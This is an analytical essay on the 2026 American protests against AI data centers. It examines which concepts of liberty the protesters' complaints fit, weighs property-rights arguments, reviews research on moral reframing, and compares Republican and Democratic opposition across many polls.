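Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known account of freedom from interference, which he called negative liberty, in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. On this view, I am free to the extent that other people do not stop me from doing what I could otherwise do. I am less free if someone locks me in a room, but not if I simply can't jump ten feet in the air, because no person is preventing me. The interfering person can be an official or a private citizen. Berlin also pointed out that this kind of freedom does not depend on democracy, since a tolerant dictator might leave people alone and a majority might vote to interfere with them constantly.

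Philip Pettit developed a different idea of freedom in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that people are unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to take their interests into account. Pettit calls this condition domination. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave might seem free in Berlin's sense, but he has to keep his master happy because the master could change his mind tomorrow. Pettit also holds that interference need not make people unfree if they can properly control it, as citizens can with a fair law they are able to contest. He applies the idea to private power as well as to the state, so it suits a complaint against technology companies well.

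Self-government is the freedom of a group to run its own affairs. In an 1819 lecture, Benjamin Constant called this the liberty of the ancients, because citizens of ancient city-states took part directly in public decisions. Constant warned that a self-governing people could still leave the individual with almost no private freedom, since even an assembly in which everyone votes can exile one of its members.

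The phrases from Humans First and Kremer express more than one idea. The phrase "unchecked and unwanted" in the table comes from Kremer's June announcement of the day of protest, which TechRadar quoted.

| Phrase or complaint | Idea of liberty it fits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Big AI imposing on our lives" | Freedom from interference | Companies affect people who want them to stay away |
| "unaccountable", "unchecked" | Freedom from unchecked power | Nobody can make the companies justify what they do |
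| Nondisclosure agreements, shell companies | Freedom from unchecked power | Residents cannot challenge a plan they do not know about |
| "no say from communities", "unwanted" | Self-government | The community did not make the decision |
| "no informed consent" | Freedom from interference or self-government | It depends on whether each person or the whole community must consent |
| Mass surveillance | Freedom from unchecked power | The ability to watch people gives power over them even if nobody uses it |

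When free-market conservatives talk about liberty, they usually mean freedom from interference. Only one phrase in the Humans First text clearly concerns interference, and most of the text is about power and self-government. Humans First was using a familiar conservative word for a demand closer to democratic control.

The charge that the buildout is "unaccountable" is partly right, though in many cases it would be more accurate to say that accountability came too late. Opponents had already unseated council members in Festus and blocked or delayed many projects. Humans First celebrates "Town councils voted out" and "Officials recalled" on its test page, which is hard to reconcile with communities having no say. But voting out a council after it has approved a project may not stop the project, because the developer may already have permits and contracts that a new council cannot easily cancel.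 *Data Centers and Community Priorities* (2026), from the science policy center Caltech LCSSP, found that communities objected to learning about critical decisions when projects were already well underway.

A company can also answer this complaint without giving up its data centers. Jander reports that Microsoft has said it will stop using nondisclosure agreements with local governments. That would make its projects easier to contest, but residents who simply don't want a data center would have little reason to be satisfied.

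### A farmer who wants to sell

How people judge a data center dispute depends a lot on which idea of liberty they have in mind. Suppose a farmer agrees to sell 300 acres to a data center developer, but the neighbors persuade the county board to refuse the necessary rezoning, and the sale falls through.

If liberty means freedom from interference, the board has infringed the farmer's liberty. The farmer had a willing buyer, and other people used the law to prevent the sale. The sale itself would not have stopped the neighbors from doing anything on their own land. They would have a stronger complaint if the data center drained their wells or kept them awake with noise, because the developer would then be interfering with them. People in Newton County, Georgia, have blamed a Meta data center for taking water from local wells, according to Jander.

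Higher electricity bills are a harder case. They leave a household with less money, but Berlin counted a lack of money as a lack of liberty only if we believe that other people's arrangements are responsible for it. The neighbors would argue that they are, since a utility and its regulators chose to spread the developer's costs over everybody's bills. Whether the neighbors are right depends on how the utility sets its rates.

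If liberty means freedom from unchecked power, the outcome matters less than the procedure. Suppose the board had instead approved the project after signing a nondisclosure agreement and holding a hearing that few people knew about. The neighbors would be subject to a power they had no chance to challenge, even if the data center was silent and used no water. Suppose the board had published the plans, heard objections, applied written standards and allowed an appeal to a court. The neighbors might still have lost, but nobody would have had arbitrary power over them. The farmer deserves the same protection. If the board can refuse a sale for any reason, including a personal grudge, it has arbitrary power over the farmer.

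If liberty means self-government, the community is free when it makes the decision itself. A fair vote would respect the community's liberty whatever the result. If the vote went against the data center, the farmer would lose the sale. If it went in favor, the neighbors on the losing side could not say that anyone had violated the community's liberty. But it is hard to decide who belongs to the community. People in Union live closer to the Kenilworth site than many of the borough's own voters do. The residents of a county might also approve a project because they will collect the taxes, while people downstream in the next county lose the water.

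Suppose the board approves the sale and the data center needs a new power line. A rancher 15 miles away refuses to let the line cross her pasture. The utility takes a strip of her land through eminent domain, the legal power to take private land for public use in return for payment.

This clearly infringes the rancher's freedom from interference. The project began with a voluntary deal, but it now depends on forcing her to sell. The utility's payment doesn't make the sale voluntary. Anyone who defended the farmer's right to sell to whomever he liked should also defend her right not to sell.

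The other two ideas give less certain answers. The utility's power is not arbitrary if it must prove a public need to a regulator who might really refuse, and the rancher can challenge the decision in court. But she could reasonably ask whether a line that mainly serves one company is for public use. Self-government does not settle her case either, because power lines are often decided by state regulators, who answer to the whole state. The voters of a large city could in effect outvote the counties the line crosses.

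Residents have described something close to this. In an oral history in The New Republic, one opponent said people had been focused on a proposed data center when they learned that it would need "gigantic transmission lines" across five counties, some of them through protected land. The mayor kept telling residents, "It's a done deal." On a podcast, the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson similarly complained that people kept telling him data centers were inevitable. People who are told a decision is final before they can object have good reason to call it unaccountable, whatever its merits.

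### Property rights against data centers, and for them

Some conservatives oppose data centers because they see them as a threat to private property. The New American, a magazine linked to the far-right John Birch Society, associates them with Agenda 21, a nonbinding 1992 United Nations plan for sustainable development. It argues that local "comprehensive plans" and "smart growth" programs carry out Agenda 21 under other names. As evidence, it quotes J. Gary Lawrence, an adviser to President Clinton's Council on Sustainable Development, who wrote in 1998 that planners avoided mentioning the United Nations because doing so would attract "conspiracy-fixated groups". Tom DeWeese, head of the property-rights group American Policy Center, has long campaigned against Agenda 21 on similar grounds.

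This is a weak argument against data centers. Lawrence's remark suggests that officials avoided an unpopular label, but it is not good evidence that the United Nations controls county zoning. The New American itself accepts that data centers "are not officially part" of the 1992 plan. A much simpler explanation for the buildout is that technology companies want more computing power and can pay for it.

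The argument also works against the people it is supposed to help, because opponents usually stop a data center through zoning and land-use planning, powers that The New American distrusts. Without county zoning, the farmer in the example could sell to the developer at once, and the neighbors could go to court only after actual damage or with convincing evidence that it was coming.

Protesters can make a better property-rights case without Agenda 21. Owners have a right to use their own land, so a developer should not be able to drain a neighbor's well or fill a neighbor's house with dust. Owners also have a right to refuse to sell, which eminent domain overrides. Lower house prices, which worried protesters in Kenilworth, fit less easily into this case, because owning a house does not include a right to what a future buyer will pay for it. A new school or a factory closure can also change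 house prices, and we would not normally say that either had violated anyone's property rights.

Free-market conservatives reply that building data centers is an exercise of property rights. *Why Conservatives Shouldn’t Fall For The Left’s Data Center Scare Tactic* (Turner, 2026) calls data centers "private construction projects with private financing" and contrasts them with California's publicly funded high-speed railway. The Institute for Policy Innovation (IPI), a free-market think tank, asks for "clear property rights" and predictable permits, and warns against letting "political panic" block construction.

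Someone who accepts these premises can easily conclude that blocking a sale is coercion. On this view, the neighbors are using the county's power to control a field they did not buy. If they want it to remain a field, they could buy it together or pay the farmer to promise not to build there. This is hard to dispute as an account of the farmer's position. The neighbors may be justified in stopping the sale, but they should admit that they are limiting the farmer's freedom to sell.

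The reply is less convincing when applied to data centers as companies actually build them. CoreWeave's project in Kenilworth comes with a state tax credit, so "private financing" doesn't fully describe it. Taxpayers who help pay for a project have a claim to be consulted that they would not have about an ordinary sale. Power lines can also require taking land from owners who refuse to sell. The free-market argument would be stronger if it were made as firmly against the subsidies and forced sales as it is against the neighbors' veto.

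IPI would still let policymakers require openness about water use, recycling and closed-loop cooling, which it compares to filling a swimming pool once. These rules would address some of the fears about wells and some of the secrecy, but leave the owner to decide whether to build.

Humans First would give the decision to the community. It describes the right to fight for transparency and "a fair deal" as "conservative values". American conservatives have long defended both local control and an owner's right to sell. In its published statements about communities, the group does not explain what should happen when the two conflict, as they do whenever a farmer wants to sell and the town objects.

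### The left's language of democracy and consent

Writers on the left also complained about exclusion but usually called it a threat to democracy. In The Guardian, the organizer Astra Taylor and Saul Levin defended the protesters against the charge that they merely wanted data centers to go somewhere else. According to Tenbarge's summary, they argued that the fight is also about whether people have a say in decisions that affect their lives. Humans First made nearly the same complaint when it said communities had "no say".

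Taylor has also described data centers as a chokepoint for the industry. AI companies can write software without a town's permission, but they can't build a data center without land, power and permits. A town that refuses these gains some influence over an industry that otherwise has little reason to listen to it. For Taylor, democratic control over AI includes the freedom to decide that people don't need the technology in every part of life. This gives the public a say in what companies do with AI as well as where they build.

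Cooper (2026), in *Big Tech Crashes Headlong Into American Democracy*, wrote in the same spirit for The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, which introduced the article by accusing "AI oligarchs" of trying to force data centers on the American people. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, were more doubtful about making data centers the target. They agreed that communities should weigh a data center's benefits against its costs, but they feared that the buildings were distracting people from the companies' wealth and political power. Their worry fits Pettit's account of liberty well, although they did not put it in those terms, because a company with enormous political influence could dominate people who live nowhere near a data center.

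In The New Republic, Heffernan wrote that Kenilworth's residents were refusing CoreWeave a "social license to operate", a business term for the informal community acceptance a company needs in addition to its permits. She argued that people used to call this "the consent of the governed". That phrase comes from the Declaration of Independence, so a Tea Party veteran and a democratic socialist could both use it.

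Appeals to liberty and to democracy do have different consequences. A developer can answer an appeal to liberty by claiming its own liberty to build, and the farmer can make the same kind of claim. An appeal to democracy is harder to turn around because it explicitly allows the public to overrule private choices. But people who make it must also accept votes that go against them. If most residents of a town want the tax revenue, opponents of the data center can't block it in the name of democracy and will need a different argument, perhaps about water or AI itself.

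### Signs and chants

Reporters recorded 11 different slogans about data centers or AI from four of the July 18 rallies, counting signs, chants and a message in chalk. Eight come from Kenilworth and the other three from Atlanta, Fredericksburg and Charles Town. None contains the word "liberty", "freedom" or "rights".

Water was the most common subject, with four slogans. People in Kenilworth carried the "Water plants, not servers" sign and another that read "You think this is pressure? Wait 'til there's no water pressure", and they chanted "We want water, not AI!" A young man in Fredericksburg had a sign that read "We thrive on water not data". Four other slogans simply expressed opposition, such as "NO AI" in chalk on the ground and "Hey hey, ho ho, data centers have got to go".

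The remaining three were about the people in charge. In Atlanta, protesters held signs reading "Georgia never voted for hyperscale AI data centers", the closest match to Humans First's complaint that communities have no say. Reuters saw several of these signs in a crowd of about a dozen, so somebody probably prepared them in advance. In Kenilworth, one sign told CoreWeave to get out and added "shame on Kenilworth Council and planning board", while another had "People over profit" written over a picture of the mayor. Both blame officials for a decision, which is at least part of what "unaccountable" means.

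One man in Kenilworth wore a shirt that said "Faith, Family, Freedom", but this is a general conservative slogan and may not have been about data centers.

The eleven slogans are a poor sample, because reporters tend to write down the funny or striking ones and skip repeated ones like "No data center". A sign also has room for only a few words, which tends to favor concrete concerns like water over abstract ones like nondomination. The interviews show more concern about political power than the signs do. Spaziani told Transformer, "My rights are being stripped away from me", and told Tenbarge that "No one was informed" about the project. Wilkes admired the local teenagers for filing public records requests, which she said would "force transparency".

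So people in Kenilworth did object to having no say, even though the word "liberty" was not on their signs. Since the local campaign was older than the national one, Humans First probably gave a conservative name to a grievance that people already had.

### What moral reframing can do

Giving a cause a new moral language might still help win over people who would otherwise ignore it. In what psychologists call moral reframing, an advocate argues for a position using the audience's values, which may differ from the advocate's own. Much of the research relies on moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed. According to the theory, liberals base their moral judgments mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives also give considerable weight to loyalty, authority and purity.

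Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested the idea in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013). They randomly assigned 308 people to read one of three articles, then asked them questions about the environment. One article presented environmental destruction as a harm that people have a duty to prevent, with pictures such as a forest reduced to stumps. Another emphasized purity, describing how pollution contaminates the Earth and people's bodies, with a picture of someone drinking filthy water. The third, for comparison, was about the history of neckties. Among those who read the purity article, the usual gap in concern between liberals and conservatives largely disappeared, because conservatives expressed more of it.

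In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer reported six more studies. They found that people rarely reframe arguments without help. Only 9% of liberals appealed to conservative values when asked to write an argument to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and only 8% of conservatives appealed to liberal values when arguing to liberals that English should be the official language. Other participants read arguments that the researchers had written. Conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage when the argument described gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans than when it appealed to fairness. Liberals were more willing to support military spending when they read that the armed forces help poor people overcome inequality.

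These results suggest that "liberty" could make opposition to data centers more attractive to conservatives than an argument about environmental justice would. But in the 2013 experiment, only about 100 people read each article, and only some of them were conservatives. Participants answered questions shortly after reading, so the experiment did not measure whether the effect lasted.

Later researchers tested the general idea with different texts, so these are not exact replications. Wolsko, Ariceaga and Seiden, in *Red, White, and Blue Enough to Be Green* (2016), presented protecting the environment as a matter of patriotism, purity and respect for authority, and found that conservatives moved toward environmentalist views. In two experiments with 4,138 participants in total, Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer (2023) found that a fictional presidential candidate with progressive economic policies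 won more support from conservatives and moderates when he defended those policies in terms of patriotism, family and tradition.

The results of a far larger experiment were less encouraging. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging concern about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries, including an appeal to loyalty, authority and purity. The most effective messages, neither of which was the moral appeal, raised belief in climate change by 2.3 percentage points and policy support by 2.6 points. The effects were mostly limited to people who weren't already skeptical, and no message increased the amount of tedious work that participants did to have trees planted. The study covered many countries and did not focus on American conservatives, so it doesn't refute Feinberg and Willer. It does suggest that changing what people do is much harder than changing their answers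 to a survey, and standing on a roadside in 100-degree heat takes far more effort than answering one.

None of these experiments used an appeal to liberty or dealt with data centers. Haidt added liberty to his original list of moral foundations later. He argued that liberals and conservatives both care about it, but that liberals worry more about the powerful oppressing the weak and conservatives worry more about government telling them what to do. If he is right, the word could appeal to both groups in the data center dispute, though perhaps for different reasons.

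Conservatives will also hear the other side's version. Turner and IPI appeal to property and free enterprise, which are conservative values too. In a 2004 study of competing political arguments, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found that people who heard both sides tended to choose the position that fitted their existing principles, so each argument had less influence than it might have had alone. Conservatives may therefore side with Kremer if they care most about local control, or with the farmer if they care most about property rights. To measure how many conservatives the word "liberty" persuades, researchers could show them the same proposed data center with an argument about liberty, an argument about water, or both the liberty argument and a free-market reply, and ask whether they would attend the next council meeting.

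## Do Republicans and Democrats oppose data centers alike in polls?

In most national polls from 2026 that asked about a data center near home, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats opposed one. But Democratic opposition was usually 12 to 20 percentage points higher, and Democrats felt more strongly. Republicans were also more willing to accept data centers elsewhere in the country.

The June Reuters/Ipsos poll in which a third of Americans approved of the pace of construction also found that most would oppose a data center in their own community (Reuters, 2026). Only 14% would support one for the AI projects of companies such as Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI, Reuters reported on the day of the protests. If the question named those companies, some people may have been responding to Musk as much as to the building. The other 86% may also include people who were undecided.

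*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports Gallup's first survey on the subject. Gallup asked whether people would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI, and found that 71% were opposed, 48% strongly and 23% somewhat. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant in the same survey, and that figure has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

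Some press accounts of this poll round the total to 70%, and some date it to May, when Gallup published it, although the interviews took place from March 2 to 18. Gallup asked about people's reasons in a separate web survey in April.

### Results by party

Gallup found that 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans opposed data centers, according to the environmental news outlet Grist (2026). Other pollsters found a similar pattern. Change Research polled 2,702 registered voters (*Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, 2026), and the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adult citizens around the time of the July protests (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reports a July poll for POLITICO that grouped people by their 2024 vote.

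Four polls that reported results by party followed in August and October. Embold Research surveyed 2,045 registered voters for Heatmap Pro, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) covers 2,007 adults. ITIF is a technology policy think tank that wants more data centers. The Inquirer (2026), The New York Times and Siena University jointly polled 760 likely voters in Pennsylvania. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports a CNBC poll.

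The table also includes an Economist/YouGov poll from The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026). Some pollsters gave only net figures, the share who answered favorably minus the share who answered unfavorably. If 25% support a project and 60% oppose it, net support is −35.

| Dates in 2026 | Poll | Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2–18 | Gallup | Oppose in their area | 75% | 63% |
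| March 2–18 | Gallup | Strongly oppose in their area | 56% | 39% |
| April 3–7 | Change Research | Oppose in their local area | 73–76% | 53–55% |
| May 29–June 1 | YouGov, in The Common Sense | Net rating as good for the country | −46 (Harris voters) | −10 (Trump voters) |
| June 16–July 19 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose in their area | 69% | 54% |
| July | POLITICO, in the Washington Examiner | Oppose within three miles of home | 53% (Harris voters) | 33% (Trump voters) |
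| August 8–12 | ITIF | Oppose building more in America to train AI | 41% | 24% |
| August 8–13 | Heatmap, in NationofChange | Net support near home | −75 | −43 |
| August 17–21 | The Inquirer, Pennsylvania only | Support building them in the US | no figure, but lower | just over half |
| Reported October 24 | CNBC, in Political Wire | Support near home | 4% | 24% |

Change Research gives ranges because it tested two versions of its question. ITIF classified people by how they planned to vote in the midterms, and CNBC counted voters who lean Republican as Republicans.

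### Two majorities with a gap between them

The statement that majorities of both parties oppose data centers reveals little about how closely the parties agree, because it would be true if 51% of Republicans and 99% of Democrats opposed them.

In Gallup's poll, 63% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats opposed a data center project, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap in strong opposition was wider, at 17 points, with 39% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats strongly opposed. Another 24% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats were somewhat opposed. These milder opponents made up nearly four in ten of the Republicans who opposed the project, compared with one in four of the Democrats who did.

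Mild opposition also depends more on which answers a poll offers. Gallup's four answers were all for or against, while Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and 25% did. Strong opposition was similar, at 48% in Gallup's survey and 44% in Annenberg's, but mild opposition was 23% in Gallup's and only 16% in Annenberg's. The surveys were about four months apart, so the neutral answer may not explain the whole difference, but it probably attracts people who would otherwise be mild opponents, and more of those are Republicans. In the July POLITICO poll, only a third of Trump voters were opposed.

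Net figures can make the parties look further apart than they are. Heatmap's net support figures of −43 for Republicans and −75 for Democrats differ by 32 points, but net support falls by two points when 1% of people move from support to opposition. If 10% of each party were undecided, 66.5% of Republicans and 82.5% of Democrats would be opposed. That 16-point gap is close to Annenberg's 15.

Republicans also disagree among themselves. In CNBC's October poll, 40% of people who identified with Trump's MAGA movement opposed a data center within 10 miles of home and 29% supported one. Among Republicans as a whole, support was lower, at 24%. This suggests that Trump's most committed supporters are the most open to data centers, perhaps because he promotes them. Yet in survey data reported by Grist, 53% of conservative Republicans opposed a local data center, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans.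 Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's Program on Climate Change Communication, told Grist he was not sure he had ever seen conservative Republicans closer to liberal Democrats than moderate Republicans were. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a person can be very conservative without identifying with MAGA. Kremer was appealing to conservatives willing to disagree with Trump about data centers, and these figures suggest there were many.

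### "In your area" and "in the country"

Change Research asked the same people about three locations. In April, 53% of voters opposed building data centers across the country, 65% opposed them in their local area, and 73% to 74% opposed them on property near their own homes.

Republicans' answers depended more clearly on location than Democrats' did. Between 47% and 52% of Republicans supported construction nationally, but 53% to 55% opposed it locally. Only 23% to 24% of Democrats supported it even nationally. So a typical Democratic opponent objected to the buildout as a whole, while many Republicans seem to have objected mainly to having it nearby. The Pennsylvania poll, which asked about construction in the United States, fits this account. Just over half of the state's Republicans were in favor, although six in ten voters overall were against.

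People's reluctance to have data centers nearby does not depend much on whether they already live near one. Fortune reported a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners in which only 8% of opponents lived near a data center, but without the same figure for supporters, this can't show whether living near one makes people more hostile. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) cites better evidence from Pew, which found that living near an existing or planned data center had little effect on people's views. A local fight may matter more. America Is All In (2026), a climate advocacy coalition, found that Americans overall viewed data centers slightly favorably (net +4 points), while rural residents of counties with a contested project viewed them unfavorably (net −12).

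Views of data center construction nationwide have also become negative. America Is All In found that support for building in the US exceeded opposition by nine points. In a late-August poll, YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) found that 51% considered new data centers bad for the country and 20% considered them good. The questions differ, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

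### Mentioning AI, bills or jobs

Change Research told some voters about data centers in a description that mentioned AI, and told others only that they store and process information. National opposition was 55% when the description mentioned AI and 51% when it didn't, and the local results hardly differed. Most people had probably heard enough about data centers to think of AI either way.

ITIF found a larger effect when it suggested a different purpose for the data centers. Americans supported building more of them for online banking, video streaming and photo storage by 42% to 24%, but narrowly opposed building more for training AI models, by 33% to 31%. Among people planning to vote Democratic, net support fell 26 points, from +14 for the everyday uses to −12 for AI training. Among people planning to vote Republican, it fell half as much, from +35 to +22. If this is right, part of the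 gap between the parties is about AI rather than data centers themselves.

Support falls quickly when data centers raise bills. In an early 2026 POLITICO poll described by E&E News, support for a local data center halved when pollsters added a $10 rise in monthly energy bills. At $25, 48% of the people who had been open to a data center said they would oppose it. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (2026) describes a Morning Consult poll that asked people to choose between stopping construction to reduce electricity demand and continuing it while adding electricity supply. Respondents preferred stopping by 45% to 38%, as did both Republicans and Democrats. Republicans in Change Research's poll had been far more favorable to national construction, so mentioning electricity probably affected the answers.

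Mentioning jobs does not reliably produce support. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 62% of registered voters said local governments should be cautious about data centers. Only 24% said governments should encourage them, even though that answer mentioned the jobs and tax revenue they create. But a cautious person might still approve a good project, so the 62% does not measure opposition.

*Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports a July AP-NORC poll of 3,424 adults in which most members of both parties favored limiting the number of new data centers. The same caution applies here, because a person could want a limit and still accept hundreds more. The poll is good evidence that Republicans and Democrats both want restrictions, but weaker evidence that they would agree on where to set the limit.

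### Why the parties differ

Concern about the environment is one likely cause of the gap. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026), which covers the same AP-NORC poll, reports that about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, compared with about four in ten Republicans. In Gallup's survey, 78% of people who worried about the quality of the environment opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who didn't. The difference was much smaller for worry about the cost and supply of energy, with 73% of those who worried opposed and 65% of those who didn't. Gallup did not test the explanation more directly by checking whether the party gap disappears among people with the same level of environmental concern.

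For its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), the University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked more than 3,200 adults to explain their views in their own words. "Water" and "power" were the most common words among opponents in both parties, while "environment" was much more common among Democrats. The institute also asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% said they would accept only payments above $1 million. These offers were hypothetical, and a household given a real one might take less or refuse altogether.

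In a later experiment, the National Security Institute compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judged the other facilities on their own advantages and disadvantages, but treated a data center as a question about the AI industry. This agrees with ITIF's results. *The opposition to data centers* (2026), a presentation by Public First, which conducted ITIF's poll, also found considerably more opposition among people who believe AI is bad for society. Causation could run in either direction, since a fight over a local data center might also turn someone against AI.

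### Whether the gap grew

Opposition rose in both parties. Heatmap asked the same question four times over a year and found 42% opposed in August 2025 and 75% in August 2026. Robinson Meyer, Heatmap's executive editor, wrote that the shift occurred across party, age and income groups, and in both urban and rural areas. Annenberg found that opposition rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, and WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026) reported significant increases among both Democrats and Republicans.

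Democrats appear to have turned against data centers faster than Republicans in the first half of 2026. At the start of the year, 55% of MAGA Republicans who had voted for Trump supported a data center in their area, compared with 38% of other Trump voters and 36% of Harris voters, according to a POLITICO story that Viral Trends Report (2026) reposted. By July, Harris voters were 20 points more likely than Trump voters to oppose a data center within three miles. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, concluded that attitudes had become both more negative and more polarized over those six months. Change Research found less change in the gap between the parties. Their support for national construction differed by 23 points in December and by 23 to 29 points in April.

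After July the evidence is much weaker. Overall opposition seems to have kept growing. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reported in October that 50% of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of home, up from 28% in January, but it did not break that figure down by party. In June, Rasmussen Reports told 1,129 likely voters that the industry was building "massive" data centers to meet demand from AI, then asked them about one in their community (*Questions*, 2026). The conservative site ConservativeHQ reported that 52% were opposed. In November, after the midterms, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put the figure at 57%.

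Comparing party results from different pollsters cannot show a trend this small. Total opposition in polls reported between August and October ranged from 46% in ITIF's to 75% in Heatmap's, largely because the questions and answer options varied. The polls show only that a substantial gap between the parties still existed in October, when CNBC found 80% of Democrats opposed and 4% in support. With few Democrats left to join the opposition, any further growth in opposition would have to come mostly from Republicans or independents, which would narrow the gap.

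### Opposing a data center and voting on it

People can dislike data centers without caring enough to change their vote. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 likely voters on July 19 and 20, immediately after the protests. Asked for the most important issue, 28% chose threats to democracy, 27% the economy, 16% immigration and 13% health care. That leaves 16% for all other issues combined, so the share who chose data centers was almost certainly far smaller than 16%. Some people who chose the economy may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

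Other questions suggest that the issue could still affect close races. In POLITICO's October poll, 47% said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data center, and 36% said the same of a Republican. Party made little difference when the candidate supported the data center, with about 41% less likely to support a Republican and 39% less likely to support a Democrat. Such questions tend to exaggerate an issue's influence because they ask voters to consider it alone, without the candidate's positions on taxes, abortion or immigration. Also, 46% of people did not know where their own House candidate stood on data centers.

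Voters also increasingly believed that the two parties had taken different sides. Nearly half named Republicans as the party most eager to build, up from 38% in January, and 44% named Democrats as the party that would stop local development. Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette Law School poll, told Pluribus News that data centers "don't have a partisan friend", which is still a fair description of local opinion.

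### Opposing data centers and distrusting AI

In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans also said the government had done too little to regulate AI itself.

But distrust of AI does not explain why opposition to data centers rose so quickly. In Annenberg's surveys, local opposition grew by 12 points in four months, while opinions about AI's future effects on the country and about regulation barely changed. Heavy AI users were much less pessimistic about those effects than people who never used AI, but they were almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60% versus 64%). Views of AI may help explain who opposes data centers, but something else, such as news coverage or higher electricity bills, must have caused the increase.

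MAGA supporters in CNBC's poll were more favorable to AI development than to data centers near their homes. Nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% favored a pause. Fewer than a third would support a data center within 10 miles of their homes.

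## Where do opponents on the left and right agree, and where do they part?

People on the left and right usually give the same reasons for objecting to a particular data center. They differ more about what AI is doing to the country, and most about whether government should stop construction, pause it or only set conditions.

### Complaints that both sides make

Both sides resent secrecy. Humans First condemns "backroom deals" and nondisclosure agreements on its campaign page. Opponents on the left make the same complaint in western New York, where the Tonawanda Seneca Nation is fighting a proposed data center beside a forest that matters to its culture. The county's development agency signed a nondisclosure agreement, so residents cannot learn which technology company the building would serve, according to *Everybody Hates Data Centers*, an account by the left-wing organizer Messersmith-Glavin.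 In Tucson, Arizona, residents have shouted at officials to say whether they signed such agreements. Some officials replied that they could not answer, Del Valle told The Verge.

Electricity bills also worry people of all political views. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) quotes Seth Gladstone of Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigned for a moratorium in New York: "No one wants to pay exponentially more for electricity." On the right, Tucker Carlson complained of being told that "I can't have electricity or water because the machines need it". Dana Fisher of American University told Grist that the war with Iran had raised energy prices, so people were more alert to anything that might raise them again. Much of this worry is about future bills, since Grist notes that in most places data centers are not yet the main cause of higher bills.

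Concerns about water have led people to oppose data centers in places with very different politics. In Box Elder County, Utah, where Trump won nearly 80% of the vote in 2024, rural conservatives are fighting a 40,000-acre project. They fear for the shrinking Great Salt Lake and object to the project's tax breaks. In June, voters in left-leaning Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centers, partly to protect drinking water.

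Both sides have also noticed that data centers employ few people once construction ends. Del Valle's interviewer estimated at most a few hundred per site. He grew up in Wisconsin near tractor and car factories that have since closed, and argued that people will put up with pollution from an industry that employs them. People who live near a data center have to put up with pollution too, but they get much less in return.

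According to Grist, Data Center Watch found that Republican officials more often raised tax incentives and strain on the grid, while Democratic officials emphasized the environment. The protesters' concerns do not follow party lines as closely. Faber, on the left, wants to end New Jersey's corporate tax breaks, and the Trump voters in Spring Hill talked about chemicals in their groundwater.

### Reasons that belong mainly to one side

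A conservative woman in Florida told Del Valle that she did not want a blight on "our nice rolling hills". Del Valle called this concern for rural character right-wing, but said that much of the hostility to development was neither right nor left. New York Democrats also care about farmland, and their moratorium bill would require an environmental review that covers it.

Humans First puts its warnings about children in conservative language, but some on the left share the fear. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York mentioned sexually explicit deepfakes of women and children when she introduced a moratorium bill in the House, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

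Suspicion of "globalists", an international elite supposedly working against national independence, comes mainly from the right. It underlies The New American's attempt to link data centers to a United Nations plan. On its campaign page, Humans First instead blames "urban elites" in the United States.

Climate change is the clearest left-wing reason for opposing data centers. Saul Levin was campaigns director of the Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labor and social justice groups that closed at the end of 2025. Yoder (2026), in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, reported that he then turned to fighting data centers. The conservatives Del Valle met worried about pesticides and industrial chemicals, but these are local pollutants, and people can want them out of their well water without accepting anything about global warming.

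Opponents on the left also argue that data centers harm some communities more than others. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued Elon Musk's company xAI over gas turbines that power its data centers in the Memphis area, where Black neighborhoods already have heavy industrial pollution. Honor the Earth, an Indigenous group, counts at least 106 data centers proposed on or near Native land.

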